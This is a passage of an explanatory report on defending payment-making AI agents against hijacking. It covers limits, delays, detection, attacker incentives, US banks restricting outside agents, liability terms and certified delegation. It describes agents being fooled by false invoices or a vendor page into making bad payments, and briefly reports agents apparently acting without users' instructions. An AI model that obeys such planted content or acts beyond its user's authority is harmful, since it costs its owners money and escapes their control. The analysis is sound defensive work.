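In the worked example with a $500 limit, cutting any one of these terms by just over 85% makes the attack unprofitable. Halving three of them does too, because the thief then gets $125 from an attack that cost $150. Three mediocre defences may well cost less than one excellent one, provided the thief can't get round all three in the same way.

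These percentages depend on what the attack costs. If AI reduced the cost from $150 to $10, the defender would have to cut the thief's revenue by more than 99%. So defences that only make theft less likely or less rewarding lose value as attacks get cheaper. But a payment thief gains nothing from an agent that cannot send money, even if the attack is free.

This is a good reason to start with narrow permissions, which also work against false evidence, though they limit what the agent can do. Permissions need particular care when one agent hands work to another. In an illustration by Darapaneni and colleagues, each handover loses 3% of what the user intended, so a chain of five loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. They recommend that no agent receive more authority than the agent that gave it the job.

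Spending limits are the next best choice for agents that have to make payments. They should cap each payment and the weekly or monthly total, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them. The owner has to set them low enough to make theft unprofitable and high enough for the agent to be useful, but there may be no level that does both.

Delaying an agent's actions helps only if someone checks them in the meantime. Lohn assumes detection happens at a steady rate, so the chance of going unnoticed falls exponentially with time. If the owner would notice a false payment after a day on average, holding payments for one day would leave 37% of them unnoticed, and holding them for three days would leave 5%. But if she checks her account only once a month, a three-day hold would leave about 90% unnoticed. Delays suit flour bills better than share trades, because a trade may be worthless a day later.

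Reversible payments have a similar weakness. They also shift risk to honest sellers, who could ship goods and then lose the payment. Sellers may respond by charging more or refusing to sell to agents.

Better detection and training can protect every user at once, but attackers can practise against them more easily than against other defences. A user would be unwise to give an agent access to a savings account just because the latest model resists more attacks in tests.

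Defenders can also waste money on the wrong entry point. In Varshney and Wu's model, the attacker picks the most rewarding route through the network, so extra protection on any other route gains the defender nothing. A bakery would make this mistake if it spent heavily on protecting its website while its agent paid invoices from strangers.

### Defence and inventive attackers

Defences that stop ordinary attackers can increase the incentive to develop new attacks. Varshney and Wu modelled ten types of attacker with different costs. As weak detection improved, the number of types that could make a profit fell from four to zero, but the amount it was worth paying to develop a new way around the defences rose by 36%, from 0.824 to 1.124 in the model's units.

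In the worked example, the known attack earns the attacker $850. Suppose a new method would earn $5,000 before development costs. While the known attack still works, the new one is worth developing only if it costs less than $4,150 to develop. Once defenders have made the known attack worthless, the attacker can justify spending up to $5,000.

Thieves earn no more from the new method than they did from the old one, so their switching is no argument against stopping the old one. Most thieves also lack the skill to invent a method, and some may leave for other work. But a defender who tests only against known attacks could see those attacks disappear and wrongly conclude that the problem is over. Varshney and Wu suggest shifting some testing towards rare, unfamiliar attacks as ordinary defences improve. Their numbers come from an invented phone network, so they aren't estimates of how often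 AI agents will face such attacks.

### Unauthorised agents in bank accounts

Banks have already had to decide how much authority to allow other companies' agents. In October 2026, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that major US banks were detecting unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts. Engadget covered the same report in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026).

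"Unauthorised" here generally means the bank hadn't given permission. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, although most banks require customers to log in themselves. Some agents also phoned call centres or appeared to act without instructions from their users. Mills relied on unnamed sources for this, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms."

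Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions, according to the same sources. This makes fraud harder to detect, because a hijacked agent may log in with the same password as one doing its job and behave similarly. Customers who share their passwords also let the agent do anything they can do themselves, when it may only need to read a balance.

Several banks responded by narrowing what agents could do. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that within a week, large banks had settled on the same rule, which let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. According to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026), Citi lets customers give approved services read-only access but doesn't allow agents to log in. Bank of America said that it would limit agents until it had worked out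 who was liable for the payments they authorised, and that a person should approve money leaving an account.

If the banks can enforce these rules, a hijacked agent can't move money from those accounts, however easy it is to fool. It might still reveal balances and past payments, which would help a thief choose victims.

The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. A rule that stops thieves from emptying an account may also stop a customer's agent from finding a better savings rate.

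### Who pays when an agent is hijacked

If a thief gets the bakery's agent to pay a false invoice, the loss could fall on the owner, the company that made the agent, the bank or the seller whose system handled the payment. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that existing US law doesn't allow anyone to hold an agent itself legally responsible.

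Several US banks have rewritten their terms to put the loss on the customer. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* announced new terms on outside AI tools, taking effect November 24, 2026. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which cites Wired, the bank treats an agent's transactions as approved by the customer, even if the agent misunderstood its instructions or exceeded its limits. The bank also says it has no duty to check whether the customer allowed what the agent did. The terms make an exception where consumer-protection law requires one.

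Citi's terms go further by making customers responsible even if someone hacks an outside agent they have given access, according to the Korean-language report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

It is unclear how far such terms would hold up. US law caps what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, but a customer who gave an agent her password may have authorised any transfer the agent made with it. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky", and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test consumer-protection law and lead to litigation. In December 2026, regulators were examining whether the banks' liability policies were unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

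The banks want AI companies to pay. The Korea Daily quotes PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, as saying AI developers must bear responsibility for transaction accidents. Merchants are also protecting themselves. Amazon has blocked purchases through Meta's Muse, and United Airlines said it would limit ticket purchases by AI.

Who pays for losses matters for security as well as fairness, because it affects who spends on protection. Suppose a million customers of one agent maker expect to lose $10 each per year, or $10 million in total. By the 37% rule, a maker that had to cover all the losses would spend up to about $3.7 million a year to prevent them, and one that covered a tenth would spend up to about $370,000. A maker that covered none would spend only what it needed to protect its reputation, even though it may be best placed to make the agents harder to fool.

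Making the agent's developer pay for everything would create a different problem. Customers would have less reason to set low limits or read their invoices, and dishonest ones could stage a hijacking and claim a refund. The developer also can't reverse a bank transfer or freeze a money mule's account. Each party can reduce some part of the thief's profit more cheaply than the others can:

| Party | What it can do most cheaply | Its reason to act if users bear all losses |
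|---|---|---|
| User | Set limits, narrow permissions, review payments | Strong, if the user understands the risk |
| Agent maker | Make the model harder to fool, offer safe default settings | Reputation and competition |
| Bank | Delay or reverse payments, freeze mules' accounts | Weaker than if it had to refund them |
| Merchant | Show accurate prices, refund mistaken orders | Avoiding disputes and keeping customers |

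Splitting the loss among the user, the agent's maker and the bank would give each of them some reason to prevent theft. For example, the user could bear losses up to a small fixed amount, while the maker and the bank shared the rest. The user would then still have a reason to check invoices, but one theft wouldn't ruin her.

Any split requires evidence of what went wrong. In the manufacturer example, the bad orders had several causes: the vendor's page, the software that fetched it, the model that followed it, the agent's authority to place orders and the month between reviews. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that no liability rule can work without a record that connects these causes. Banks lack such a record today. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A log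 of the user's instructions that the agent couldn't alter would help distinguish a hijacked agent from a customer who had changed her mind.

### Who decides whether an agent may act

Before anyone can divide the losses, someone has to decide whether the agent may use the account. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines whether the user or the platform, such as a bank or shop, should make that decision. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to let software use privileges she already has. She must be able to withdraw her permission, and the software can't do more than she could.

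Zhang and Xu model a user, a company that makes agents, and a platform. Each must invest before knowing exactly how the others will behave, and no contract can cover everything that might happen. The parties later bargain over the value they have created. Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements.

If the platform decides which agents get access, it can block agents to protect its systems. But it can also wait until users and agent makers have invested in working with it, then threaten to shut them out unless they accept worse terms. Economists call this hold-up. Users and agent makers who expect it will invest less, including in ways to comply with the platform's rules.

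If the user decides, the threat disappears, but the agent's maker has too little reason to invest in safety, because some of the harm from a careless agent falls on the platform and on other people. For example, an agent might overload a website or expose someone else's messages.

Under the third arrangement, certified delegation, an agent that meets a standard for things like security, record-keeping and the user's permission gets access, and the platform can't refuse it merely because it is software. The platform can still block any agent that fails to meet the standard. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, this arrangement loses less value than the other two, but they chose the numbers for illustration and didn't estimate them from real disputes.

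Large US banks are now close to the first arrangement, with an exception for read-only access. Certification could let a well-designed agent pay bills without the customer handing over a password. The bank would know it was dealing with an agent and could apply a separate spending limit, which would help with fraud checks and disputes.

A certificate records how an agent performed in tests, but attackers can start looking for new methods the day after it passes. If certification is expensive, it may also leave only a few approved agents, all with access to bank accounts, which would make each one a more valuable target. A certifier would need to retest agents regularly and suspend certificates quickly, and banks would still need limits that work when a certified agent fails.
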